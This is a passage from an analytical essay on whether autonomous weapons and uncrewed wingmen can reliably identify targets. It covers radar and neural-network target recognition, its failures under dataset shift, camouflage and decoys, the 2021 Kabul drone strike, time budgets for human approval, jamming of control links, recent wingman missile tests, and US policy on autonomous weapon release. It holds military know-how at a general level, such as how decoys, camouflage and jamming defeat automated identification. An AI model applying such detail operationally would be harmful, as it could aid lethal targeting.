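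A list of victories is good evidence that long-range shots have become more effective, but weaker evidence that identification has become reliable, because it omits the times a crew held fire on a contact it could not identify. An autonomous wingman would have to hold fire in those cases too. The 1991 rules could be turned into software fairly easily, since a computer can check for two kinds of evidence and block a shot without both, but the conditions around them would be harder to reproduce. The coalition had radar aircraft overhead, a central schedule of its own flights and almost no airliners in the area. An air force that sent autonomous wingmen into a crowded sky without that support could follow the same rules and make many more mistakes.

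## Identifying a target on the ground

Clutter usually makes targets harder to detect on the ground than in the air, but identifying them can be easier because many ground targets are stationary and some stay at a known location for years.

### From image to label

Drones and missiles observe the ground with cameras, infrared sensors and radar. Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from echoes collected along the flight path of the aircraft carrying it, and it works by day or night and through cloud. At a resolution of 0.3 metres, a tank hull 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide covers about 23 points by 12. This image has two dimensions, whereas a range profile of an aircraft has only one.

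*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-stage design that Lincoln Laboratory, an American military research centre, proposed in 1993. The software first searches the whole image for possible targets, then examines them more closely to reject natural clutter, and finally sorts the rest by type.

A common first step in searching a radar image is to flag any point much brighter than its surroundings. In the simplest model of radar clutter, the chance that a background point exceeds *T* times the average power is e^(−*T*), so a threshold of 13.8 times the average gives about one false alarm per million points. An image 10 kilometres square with a point every 0.3 metres has about 1.1 billion points, so this threshold would flag about 1,100 background points. Towns produce more false alarms than the model predicts, because metal roofs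 and walls reflect strongly. A fighter's radar pointing up at the sky has far less background to reject.

Much modern target-identification software uses a neural network trained on labelled pictures. The network gives each type on its list a score and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. Each type's share is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all types. If a tank scores 5, an armoured personnel carrier 3 and a lorry 1, the tank gets about 87 per cent.

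If the scores are 2, 0 and −2, the tank still gets 87 per cent, although the picture matches all three types less well. The percentage measures how far the best match is ahead of the others on the list, so the system can label a bulldozer as a tank with high confidence if bulldozers are not on the list.

### Cover, decoys and weather

A wall or a row of trees can hide part of a vehicle from a camera, and hills and buildings cast radar shadows that conceal whatever is behind them. Crews change a vehicle's outline and radar echo when they turn the turret, hang netting and branches on the hull or strap crates to the deck. A damaged tank that has lost its turret may no longer match the library. A burnt-out tank may still match well enough to attract another missile, which wastes the weapon but seldom kills anyone.

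An enemy can use decoys to exploit the same matching process. In a US exercise in late 2020, soldiers and marines used satellite pictures and an algorithm to identify an inflatable tank, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. The inflatable was the intended target, but in a war the same result could have led them to waste a missile. An infrared camera may reveal that a decoy has no warm engine, unless the enemy has put a heater inside.

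Snow and rain change the background and cover parts of a vehicle. According to Nordot, Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Project Maven, the US military's image-recognition programme, did so about 60 per cent of the time, and 30 per cent in snow. Newer software may well score higher, so the drop in snow is more informative than the scores.

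Civilian vehicles that look like military ones cause the most dangerous errors. An excavator's tracks and long arm can look like a tank's tracks and gun, and armies drive many of the same lorries, pickups and jeeps as farmers and builders. Better images help distinguish an excavator from a tank, but they do not help distinguish a militia's pickup from a civilian's when both are the same model.

### Accuracy in new places and conditions

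Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how well a network trained to recognise vehicles in some places recognises them in others. The main experiments used *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a collection of radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. A network trained on vehicles standing on sandstone and bare soil named the right type in 96.8 per cent of new images from those two scenes, but in only 22.8 per cent of images from factory, urban and woodland scenes. Guessing would have scored 2.5 per cent.

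Part of the drop came from the networks' reliance on the background. When Shaya blanked out the vehicles and trained a network on the surroundings alone, it identified the vehicle type correctly 75.6 per cent of the time in familiar scenes, but only 6.9 per cent of the time in new ones. Showing a network only the vehicle raised accuracy in new scenes from 22.8 to 30.8 per cent. MSTAR, an American collection of images of ten military vehicles that researchers have used since the 1990s, has the same flaw. Networks score about 99 per cent on it, and Shaya's still scored 73 per cent with the vehicles removed.

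Accuracy also fell as the radar's downward viewing angle moved further from those in the training pictures. At a difference of 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, average accuracy was 57 per cent. It was 39 per cent at a difference of 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees.

The most worrying result for a weapon is how often the network misidentified vehicles when its library was incomplete. Shaya's library had pictures of 30 vehicle types at the test angle, but pictures of the other ten only at an angle 45 degrees away. The network named those ten correctly 9 per cent of the time and labelled 89.5 per cent of their pictures as one of the other 30 types. Shaya proposes comparing the viewing angle with those in the library and passing the picture to an analyst when the gap is large. An autonomous weapon has no analyst, so it would have to hold fire in those cases.

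These figures probably exaggerate the risk of confusing a tank with a car, because telling 40 civilian models apart is much harder. But they show that a high score in one place is poor evidence of accuracy in another.

Camouflage also makes vehicles harder for software to identify in photographs. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle. They scored it by mean average precision, which measures how well software finds, labels and locates the vehicles on a scale from 0 to 100. The score fell from 86.6 on uncovered vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Foliage lowered it the most, to 54.1.

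Most of the photographs were close-ups, so the detector's main difficulty was telling similar vehicles apart rather than finding them. When Stein and colleagues used image-editing software to add camouflage to some of the training pictures, the score on camouflaged vehicles recovered to 69.9. Training on such pictures therefore helps, although the test set had only 303 camouflaged pictures.

Small vehicles seen from the air are even harder to identify. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens et al., 2026) tested public models on 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and Norway. No model scored more than 10 out of 100 on objects seen from above that covered less area than 32 by 32 pixels. The test also merged cars, vans and tanks into one class, so even a perfect score would not have shown that a model could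 tell them apart. Purpose-built software should do much better, because these models were not trained on the military images and some lost marks for leaving a gun barrel outside the box they drew around a vehicle.

A model's accuracy can also vary within one war. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues tested a general-purpose image model on 289 pictures of vehicles from three videos filmed in Ukraine. It was right 81 per cent of the time on the first video, 45 per cent on the second and 88 per cent on the third. An army that had tested the model on only the first and third videos would have overestimated its accuracy on the second.

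### Ground targets from easiest to hardest

The table ranks six kinds of ground target roughly from the easiest to identify to the hardest.

| Target | Main evidence of identity | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed installation | Coordinates that people checked beforehand | The records are wrong or out of date |
| Air-defence radar that is transmitting | Frequency and pulse pattern | It belongs to a friend, or switches off |
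| Armoured vehicle in open country | Shape, heat and position | Decoys, camouflage, the same type on both sides |
| Vehicle in a town | A partial view of its shape | Civilians drive the same model nearby |
| Dual-use building | Coordinates and intelligence on its current use | The military use has ended or never existed |
| Person | Clothing, weapon and behaviour | Fighters wear no uniform, or civilians carry rifles |

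Analysts can study a bunker for weeks, and the weapon then only has to reach the right coordinates. Mistakes come from the records used to choose the target, as in the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

An air-defence radar is easy to identify while it transmits, because airport and weather radars send different signals. An attacker can still be wrong about whose radar it is. In March 2003, an American F-16 attacked the radar of an American Patriot battery in Iraq after the radar locked on to the aircraft, but nobody was hurt.

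Tanks have no civilian version. In open country, an attacker can often look at one from several angles. Because tanks move slowly, a tank's position relative to the front line is also fairly good evidence of which side it belongs to. That evidence matters in Ukraine, where both armies use the T-72.

All three may be easier to identify than a silent aircraft beyond visual range, because the aircraft moves too fast for its position to be good evidence of whose it is. But if controllers have tracked the aircraft from an enemy runway, it may be easier to identify than a tank hidden under netting. Comparing fighters with bunkers therefore leads to a different conclusion from comparing them with cars.

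The other ground targets in the table are usually harder to identify than aircraft. In a town, an autonomous weapon's sensors may detect only half a lorry between two buildings, with similar lorries on the next street. If a building is a military objective only because of how it is used, even a perfect image may not show whether it is one. In February 1991, American aircraft bombed the Amiriyah shelter in Baghdad, which planners believed was a command post. They were right that it was a hardened bunker, but hundreds of civilians were sleeping inside and more than 400 died.

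Software can find a person and often a rifle, but if fighters dress as civilians, the picture may not show which people are fighters.

### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Ukraine has used software on a large scale to guide weapons onto ground targets. In the usual arrangement, known as last-mile targeting, a pilot selects an object on the screen while the video link still works. The drone then continues towards it even if jamming cuts the link, according to the Kyiv Independent. One Ukrainian company sells the vision module for roughly $70.

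A person chose the target, so this is not an autonomous engagement. The drone follows that target much as a heat-seeking missile follows the aircraft a pilot picked. Trench Art dates large-scale use of this guidance to 2025 on short-range drones and 2026 on longer-range, fixed-wing ones.

The best outside evidence comes from interviews. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that people remained critical to decisions to attack and that fully autonomous warfare was still an aspiration. According to The Decoder, CSIS drew on dozens of interviews with soldiers and manufacturers and found no system in Ukraine that finds, selects and attacks targets by itself. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote about Ukraine's AI-enabled systems for CSIS, told Breaking Defense that they often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine (*Trained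 on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones*, 2025). The estimate is plausible, since jamming defeats many manually guided drones, but it does not come from a controlled trial. It also measures whether drones reach their targets, not whether the targets were correct.

Accounts of the longer-range Hornet drone differ. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) reports that Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto Russian targets as they find them. That would probably be autonomous engagement if no one approved the individual targets. But Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that the Hornet stays in contact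 with its operator by satellite and uses target lock when a steep dive breaks the link. He said all systems now on the battlefield largely keep a person in control. The drone may be able to operate in both ways. Zhluktenko is closer to the units that fly it, though he has reason to present their practice as careful.

The Ukrainian government makes stronger claims. Its defence ministry says that the LITAVR drone identifies a target and guides itself to impact. According to Business Insider, Ukraine also says that its drones hit 41 Russian aircraft at their bases in June 2025, and that some of the drones lost contact, followed a planned route and armed their warheads automatically when they detected a target. American officials put the number of aircraft hit at about 20. Even if the claim about autonomy is true, a bomber parked on a Russian air base is easy to identify, because its type is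 visible from above and its location shows that it is Russian. The same bomber in flight with its transponder off would be much harder to identify.

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an unconfirmed report that drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. A Ukrainian drone developer told Euromaidan Press in *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that both sides have such a capability but do not use it widely. The developer's account makes the test credible but does not prove it happened. None of these accounts includes the rate at which drones hit the wrong vehicle or person, which is needed for a comparison with air combat.

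Oleksii Hetman, a Ukrainian military analyst, says in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that the software compares camera images with stored examples and does not understand the situation as an operator does. Operators can also misunderstand the situation.

### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

In the last days of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone attacked a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul and killed three men and seven children, all civilians. One of the men, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, according to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021). Three of the children were aged two or three, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict.

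People chose the target. A suicide bomber had attacked Kabul airport three days earlier, and an American team in Qatar was looking for the next attacker. Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* reports that the team wrongly identified Ahmadi as a threat and followed his car around the city. The Intercept (2021) reports that the surveillance lasted eight hours.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, blamed errors in execution, confirmation bias and communication failures. His team interviewed 29 people, but the Pentagon classified the full report, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Outsiders therefore cannot check how much each cause contributed.

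Video from two minutes before the launch showed a child in the compound, but nobody noticed at the time, according to CBS News. Said found the child while reviewing the footage without the pressure of an imminent attack. Software that marks every person in a video might have detected the child, and a warning could have led the team to hold fire.

The team also mistook Ahmadi's car for the white Corolla in a report of an imminent attack, according to The Post Millennial. It had recognised the model correctly, but white Corollas are very common in Kabul, so the match was weak evidence. A partly similar error in air combat would be to recognise a MiG-29 correctly but mistake which side it belongs to.

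The team's largest error was misinterpreting what Ahmadi did. He drove around the city, stopped at several places and loaded containers into the car, which the team took as preparation for a bombing. A New York Times investigation found that he had been doing his job and carrying water home. Software could have labelled the car, the man and the containers correctly without revealing the mistake. Once the team suspected him, they had more ordinary actions to misread the longer they watched. This weakens Deptula's argument that a drone can stay overhead until its operators are sure, because their confidence can grow even when their interpretation is wrong.

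Said called the circumstances very unusual and advised against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disagrees, arguing that the findings raise questions about the programme's basic methods. The fear of another bombing made this case exceptional, but inferring a stranger's intentions from the places he visits is risky even when no attack is expected.

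Most fighter combat does not require inferring intent from behaviour, because in a war an enemy fighter is normally a lawful target whatever its pilot intends. Ahmadi's car could be a lawful target only if someone was using it for an attack, so his behaviour was the main evidence. The closest cases in the air are a civil aircraft suspected of carrying explosives and an unidentified aircraft approaching a border in peacetime.

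The Kabul strike does not show that a machine would have done worse than the team. A weapon limited to tanks and missile launchers would not have attacked the Corolla, but it would not have attacked a real car bomb either. To stop car bombs, an autonomous weapon would need permission to attack ordinary cars based on how people behave around them. An autonomous wingman hunting enemy fighters in a declared war would not need that permission.

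## Time, radio links and human control after identification

In air combat beyond visual range, a person usually has time to approve a shot, whereas Deptula's argument for speed assumes that people decide too slowly. Identifying the target takes longer than approving the shot, and the time available for identification depends mostly on when the sensors first detect the target.

### An engagement at 60 kilometres

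Suppose two fighters head straight at each other, each flying at 300 metres a second, about the speed of sound at high altitude. They close at 600 metres a second, so from 60 kilometres apart they meet in 100 seconds. If one fires at that distance and its missile averages 900 metres a second, the missile and the target close at 1,200 metres a second and meet after 50 seconds. These figures are only illustrative, because real missiles accelerate and then slow down as they coast, and real targets turn.

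A pilot who already has a track and good evidence of whose aircraft it is might need five to ten seconds to approve the shot, and can do so before the target comes within range. If the sensors first detect the enemy at 150 kilometres, 150 seconds pass before the fighters are 60 kilometres apart. If a radar aircraft has tracked the enemy since it took off 400 kilometres away, more than nine minutes pass. A pilot could choose the target in that time and leave a wingman to fire at the best moment, which would not be an autonomous engagement.

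Approval delays the shot only when the evidence arrives late. In the table below, an enemy fires at a wingman from 60 kilometres, and the wingman waits for approval before firing back. The missiles perform equally, and neither aircraft turns. The wingman's missile switches on its active seeker 15 kilometres from the target, or 12.5 seconds before impact. All times count from the enemy's launch, and the enemy's missile hits the wingman at 50 seconds.

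| Wait for approval | Distance at launch | Wingman's missile switches on its seeker | Wingman's missile hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 km | 37.5 s | 50 s |
| 10 s | 54 km | 42.5 s | 55 s |
| 25 s | 45 km | 50 s | 62.5 s |
| 40 s | 36 km | 57.5 s | 70 s |

A ten-second wait makes the missile arrive only five seconds later, because the aircraft have moved closer in the meantime. With a wait of up to 25 seconds, the wingman survives long enough to guide its missile until the seeker takes over. After a longer wait, another aircraft would have to send the missile guidance updates. A ten-second wait is a disadvantage, but it would seldom decide a fight between two aircraft.

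The delay also matters less when nobody is aboard. Major General Scott Jobe, then in charge of plans at the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, said in 2022 that uncrewed wingmen would let the service take risks it would not want a pilot to take, according to The War Zone's *Autonomy With Limits Essential For Future Drones Air Force Generals Say*. If an air force is willing to lose a wingman, it can also accept the risk of making it wait. But losing the wingman may expose the crewed fighters behind it.

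A better argument for delegation is the number of decisions one pilot would face. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center* describes a hypothetical force of ten crewed fighters and 100 wingmen, or ten wingmen per pilot. If each wingman needed approval for two shots and each approval took ten seconds, one pilot would need 200 seconds, but the fighters would meet in 100. With two wingmen, the pilot would need 40 seconds.

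Instead of delegating the choice of target, a pilot can approve a whole enemy formation at once or share the work with operators elsewhere. CSIS favours control by the mission leader when a fight changes quickly, and by a command centre when many aircraft have to concentrate on one objective. Command centres have more people to approve shots, but usually depend on longer radio links.

Close combat is faster. Fighters two kilometres apart and closing at 600 metres a second pass each other in just over three seconds, which is too little time for a person to approve every burst of gunfire. A pilot could still choose the opponent beforehand and let software manoeuvre and shoot.

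### Time to identify the target

An aircraft that appears late, perhaps because it is stealthy or has been flying behind mountains, can leave very little time for identification. If it appears 30 kilometres away, the two fighters will meet in 50 seconds, and a missile fired at once would arrive in 25. A pilot might struggle to approve the shot in time, but a computer would also have had only a few seconds to observe the aircraft. Without a track from an enemy runway or a useful view of the engines, the computer's identification might be little better than a guess. When people are too slow to approve a shot, the machine's evidence is therefore often at its weakest.

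One exception is an aircraft that has already fired. The launch is strong evidence of hostility, so the machine needs less other evidence before firing back. Another exception is an area where the air force has good reason to expect only enemies.

The time for identification also affects how well a pilot's approval guards against mistakes. Two pilots might each take five seconds to approve a shot, but one who has followed the contact for nine minutes can notice that it has joined an airway or started to descend towards an airport. A pilot who first hears of the contact when a wingman asks to fire can do little except accept the identification.

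A planned strike on a ground target leaves far more time for human control than air-to-air combat does. Analysts may spend weeks studying a bunker, and a cruise missile flying at 880 kilometres an hour then takes another 68 minutes to cover 1,000 kilometres.

A mobile missile launcher may stay in one place for only a few minutes. Suppose it leaves ten minutes after a sensor first detects it. Passing on the report takes three minutes, an aircraft 50 kilometres away needs 200 seconds to arrive at 250 metres a second, and its weapon takes 40 seconds to fall. That leaves three minutes to identify the launcher from close up. If the aircraft starts 100 kilometres away, the launcher will be gone before the weapon lands, however quickly anyone approves the attack.

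| Target | Time to identify it before the shot | Weapon's flight time |
|---|---|---|
| Bunker, 1,000 km away | Days or weeks | 68 minutes |
| Mobile launcher, aircraft 50 km away | About 3 minutes close up | 40 s |
| Fighter tracked from take-off at 400 km | More than 9 minutes | 50 s |
| Fighter first detected at 150 km | 150 s | 50 s |
| Fighter first detected at 30 km | A few seconds | 25 s |

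The hunt for Iraq's mobile Scud launchers in 1991 shows that finding the target can be the slow step. By a widely cited count, crews on patrol saw 42 launches but found a target well enough to attack after only eight. The Gulf War Air Power Survey found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed a single mobile launcher. Faster approval would have helped little, because the crews mostly could not find the launchers in the dark. Software that searches faster might help a great deal, and a person could still decide whether to attack.

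A fighter that a radar aircraft has tracked from take-off gives a pilot more time to decide than many mobile ground targets do. Some engagements against both aircraft and ground targets are too fast for people, but that argument is most convincing for defence against missiles. A supersonic anti-ship missile that crosses a ship's radar horizon 25 kilometres away at 700 metres a second arrives in about 36 seconds, and a dozen may arrive together.

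### What an active-seeker missile does after launch

Until its active seeker switches on, a missile needs radio corrections from the launching aircraft, or sometimes from another aircraft, because the target keeps moving. If a target flying at 300 metres a second turns 90 degrees just after the last correction, 20 seconds later it will be about 8.5 kilometres from its predicted position, ignoring the time it takes to turn.

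A seeker's antenna has to fit inside the missile's nose. At a typical wavelength of 3 centimetres, an antenna 15 centimetres wide produces a beam about 11 degrees wide, which covers a circle about 3 kilometres across at a distance of 15 kilometres. To find a target 8.5 kilometres from its predicted position, the seeker would have to search a circle 17 kilometres across, about 32 times the area the beam covers.

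A larger search area is more likely to contain another aircraft. The missile's seeker can ignore echoes with the wrong closing speed, but the real target's closing speed also changes when it turns. A missile can seldom query a transponder, and its small radar is poorly suited to recognising aircraft types. The missile may therefore follow an aircraft that nobody selected.

This happened at sea in May 1982, when Argentine jets fired two Exocet missiles, which have active seekers, at British warships near the Falkland Islands. Decoys drew the missiles away from the warships, and they then hit the container ship *Atlantic Conveyor*, where 12 people died. The ship was carrying military helicopters and was probably a lawful target, but the pilots had not chosen it.

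The crew's ability to cancel a shot depends on the missile. The older American Sparrow followed echoes from the launching fighter's radar, so a pilot could usually spoil the shot by pointing the radar elsewhere. With an active seeker, the pilot loses this control in the last part of the flight. Some newer missiles, including the European Meteor, can be given a new target in flight, so a crew that notices a mistake early enough can steer the missile away. In the 50-second example, the crew has at most 37.5 seconds before the seeker switches on. After that, the missile may no longer respond to commands.

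When a wingman fires the missile, the pilot's order to cancel must cross two links instead of one, first to the wingman and then to the missile. If each link works 90 per cent of the time and failures are independent, the order arrives 81 per cent of the time.

Weapons used against ground targets vary just as much. A bomb dropped from 10 kilometres falls for about 45 seconds. Crews can steer a laser-guided bomb off its target by moving the laser spot, but they cannot send commands to most satellite-guided bombs after release. Operators can give some cruise missiles a new target during a flight of an hour or more.

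Even during these short missile flights, an airliner can travel almost 12 kilometres and enter the seeker's search area after the crew has checked it. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels only about 600 metres while a bomb falls. That is far enough to bring a family into the blast, but a crew can check a circle of that radius with one camera.

### Whether missiles are a precedent for choosing targets

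Deptula treats self-guiding missiles as evidence that air forces already accept autonomy. Air forces do accept a machine that finds a target again after a person has chosen it, along with some risk that it will find the wrong one. Letting a machine choose the target in the first place is a larger step, because no person has decided that there is anything in the area to attack.

A wingman also searches a much larger area than a seeker does, and for much longer. A seeker that searches a circle 17 kilometres across for 12.5 seconds covers about 227 square kilometres. A wingman that searches a box 100 kilometres on each side for two hours covers 44 times that area for 576 times as long. If other aircraft are equally common in both areas, the wingman has roughly 25,000 times as much exposure to aircraft that nobody has considered.

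The wingman has a larger radar than a missile, can combine several kinds of evidence, and can wait or return to base, whereas a missile has to hit something or crash. A wingman programmed to be cautious might make fewer mistakes per contact than a missile that has lost its target. But an air force would have to show this by testing the wingman, because the missile's record does not establish it.

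A closer precedent is a short-range shot in which the pilot launches an AIM-120 without first locking on to a target. The seeker starts searching at once and follows the first suitable echo it finds. The missile selects the target, but the pilot points it and can normally see which aircraft are in front. The precedent therefore supports letting a machine select within a small space that a person has just checked. Letting a wingman choose among four fighters in a formation the pilot had already identified would be a fairly natural extension. Weapons such as the CBU-105 provide a similar precedent for a column of tanks, so none of this makes autonomous engagement more defensible in air combat than against ground targets.

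### Jamming and lost links

Jamming is the strongest practical reason to delegate the decision to fire. If a wingman needs permission to fire, it is useless as a weapon when the enemy can block the request, and an enemy who knows this will try to do so.

The link becomes easier to jam as the wingman flies forward. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so the jammer's strength relative to the pilot's signal is proportional to (*p*/*j*)², where *p* is the wingman's distance from the pilot and *j* is its distance from the jammer. If the wingman is directly between a pilot and a jammer 150 kilometres apart, this value is (20/130)², or about 0.024, when the wingman is 20 kilometres from the pilot. At 100 kilometres it is (100/50)², or 4, so the jammer's relative strength is about 170 times greater. Narrow antenna beams, rapid changes of frequency and other aircraft that relay the signal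 can overcome much of this disadvantage, but the link is still easiest to jam where the wingman is most likely to fight.

The same jamming can weaken the evidence for a shot by blocking transponder replies, distorting radar echoes and cutting off tracks from radar aircraft. In the worked example on identification, two independent tests were right 99.8 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for one. If the second test came over the link, a wingman that lost the link would fall back to 84 per cent and lose the pilot's veto at the same time.

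Jamming usually affects the evidence about ground targets less than the evidence about aircraft. A bunker's coordinates stay valid when the radio fails, and radio jamming does not block a camera's view of a tank. A vehicle in a town is harder to identify under jamming, because information about who is using it may have to come from elsewhere by radio.

Air forces can program a wingman to respond to a lost radio link in at least three ways: hold fire and go home, finish an attack that a person has already approved, or look for new targets. Finishing an approved attack resembles last-mile targeting in Ukraine and keeps most of the military benefit when the enemy starts jamming mid-fight. It doesn't help if the enemy jams the link before anyone has chosen a target.

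The 2012 edition of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft to be designed so that, if communications failed, they would attack only targets an authorised operator had already selected. An uncrewed wingman that selected and attacked new targets after losing its link would therefore be an autonomous weapon system under the directive, even if it needed an operator's approval for every shot while the link worked.

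### What recent tests delegated

On 30 November 2025, a Turkish Kizilelma became the first uncrewed wingman known to have fired an air-to-air missile. Remotely piloted drones had done so before, such as an American Predator that fired at an Iraqi fighter in 2002. The Kizilelma detected and tracked a jet-powered target drone and used its own radar to guide a Turkish Gokdogan missile to it. According to The Strategist, a crew member in one of the accompanying F-16s most likely authorised the shot, since Baykar and the Turkish air force would have wanted tight control over a first test. That inference is reasonable but unconfirmed.

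The test of Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat in December 2025 delegated less of the search. The crew of an F/A-18F fighter detected, identified and tracked the target drone, then passed the data to the Ghost Bat and to an E-7A radar aircraft. The Ghost Bat manoeuvred into position and fired after an operator on the E-7A gave permission, and its missile hit the target. Identification and approval took place in different aircraft, so the operator relied on what the fighter's crew had found.

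On 15 July 2026, the US Air Force announced its first missile shot from a drone wingman but did not give the test date, according to Warner in *Stars and Stripes*. Anduril's YFQ-44A fired an inert AIM-120 at a digital target over the Mojave Desert (Stassis, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, 2026). New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (2026) adds that onboard software searched for the target, locked on and computed the intercept. A supervisor on the ground gave the order to fire, and the computer then released the missile.

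General Atomics' YFQ-42A also fired an AIM-120 at a digital target over the China Lake range in California in November 2026, according to *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (D'Urso, 2026).

In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot controlled a YFQ-44A in flight for the first time. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) explains that crewed fighters had flown beside both American wingmen earlier that summer without controlling them. According to ExecutiveGov, the pilot in the October test sent broad tactical orders, and the wingman's software chose the manoeuvres and carried out simulated combat tasks. Neither account mentions a weapon release. The test was closer than the July shot to how the aircraft are meant to fight, because the person in control was in a cockpit with other work to do.

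NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* describes a US Navy test on 11 December 2025 in which two target drones, controlled by Shield AI's software, took orders from a virtual F/A-18. The drones were assigned to defend patrol areas and responded by themselves when two simulated enemy aircraft approached. A Navy official called it the first fully autonomous mission beyond the visual range of the remote-control operator. This refers to the drones' distance from the operator and does not mean that they identified anything at long range.

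None of the reports describes a wingman that chose a target and fired without permission. The tests show that software can search, manoeuvre and release a missile when a person tells it to, and these tasks make up most of the work in an engagement. The tests provide little evidence about the choice of target, because each missile test had one intended target, known to everyone involved.

### DARPA's work on air combat

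The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, began with close combat. Its Air Combat Evolution programme used the X-62A, a modified F-16, to show that software could fly a fighter in a dogfight. In May 2024 an AI-controlled F-16 carried Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, at more than 550 miles an hour while it pursued a crewed jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*).

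Dogfights suit software well because the opponent is nearby, its position is known and split-second control matters. Mock dogfights flown by software are now routine, and combat beyond visual range is the next step, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. At long range, flying skill matters less, and success depends more on working out where the other aircraft are and whose they are from incomplete information.

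DARPA's current programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), aims to develop software for long-range combat between groups of aircraft, first on crewed F-16s and then on an uncrewed combat aircraft, according to DARPA's *AIR*. By July 2026, software was flying an F-16 from the ordinary fleet, adapted for the tests. A pilot stays aboard and can take control with a switch. The programme's managers plan to move from single aircraft to several at once, according to Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*.

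Brigadier General James Valpiani, who was then running the programme, said that AI could help people manage the complexity of long-range combat, but that "many hard questions remain" about its performance and trustworthiness in the confusion of war (DARPA, 2026). His caution is somewhat more credible because he was promoting the programme. The case for autonomous engagement in the air rests mostly on long-range combat, but the best flight evidence so far comes from dogfights, where identification is easiest.

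### What test ranges leave out

A closed range normally contains no airliners. A test in which every contact is a target measures only how often a wingman attacks what it should. Even if 20 shots at 20 targets all succeed, the test does not show how often the wingman would attack an airliner or anything else it shouldn't.

Testing against a digital target leaves out even more of the identification problem than testing against a target drone, because engineers decide what the target is and what data the wingman's computer receives about it. They can simulate an airliner with a broken transponder, but only if they think of it, and the simulated radar echo will be only as realistic as their model. The target drones that the Kizilelma and the MQ-28 shot down gave real radar echoes, but there was no airliner present that could be confused with them.

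An air force could test this more directly by carrying the identification software on unarmed flights near busy airways, hiding the airliners' transponder replies from it, and comparing its labels with the replies afterwards. Ruling out an error rate above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 contacts without an error. That many contacts would be easy to collect, because European controllers handle more than 30,000 flights on a busy day.

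A similar test is harder on the ground, because cars and people do not broadcast who they are. Testers would have to establish which pickups belonged to farmers before they could check the software's answers. Easier testing is an advantage of air-to-air combat that advocates seldom mention. But airline crews in peacetime follow their routes and answer their radios, so the test would be much weaker evidence of how the software would perform in the first hour of a war, when crews are turning back, navigation signals may be false and controllers are overloaded.

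### Who may release a weapon

In its announcement of the July test, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (DVIDS, 2026), the US Air Force says that its wingmen "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator can decide to release one. The announcement also quotes General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's major weapons programmes, as saying that the wingmen can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". These statements are compatible if a person approves each target and the software does the rest, but they would conflict if the "parameters" could be a box of airspace and a list of aircraft types.

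The position has been stable for several years. In 2022 Jobe said, "I'm not going to have this robot go out and just start shooting things." At the time, he saw no way to field an effective capability of this kind that also respected American values and the law of armed conflict.

This rule applies to one programme. Directive 3000.09 contains no general ban on autonomous release, although New Atlas writes that standard American protocol forbids it. Under the directive's 2023 edition, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no mode for selecting targets themselves. A wingman that always needs human permission to fire would therefore avoid the senior review, but adding a mode for choosing its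 own targets would normally require one.

Other exemptions cover supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, and supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. These weapons may select only materiel (equipment rather than people). An incoming missile is clearly materiel, but it is less clear whether a crewed fighter is. The exemptions might cover a wingman's defensive weapon, but they would not cover a wingman sent to seek out targets.

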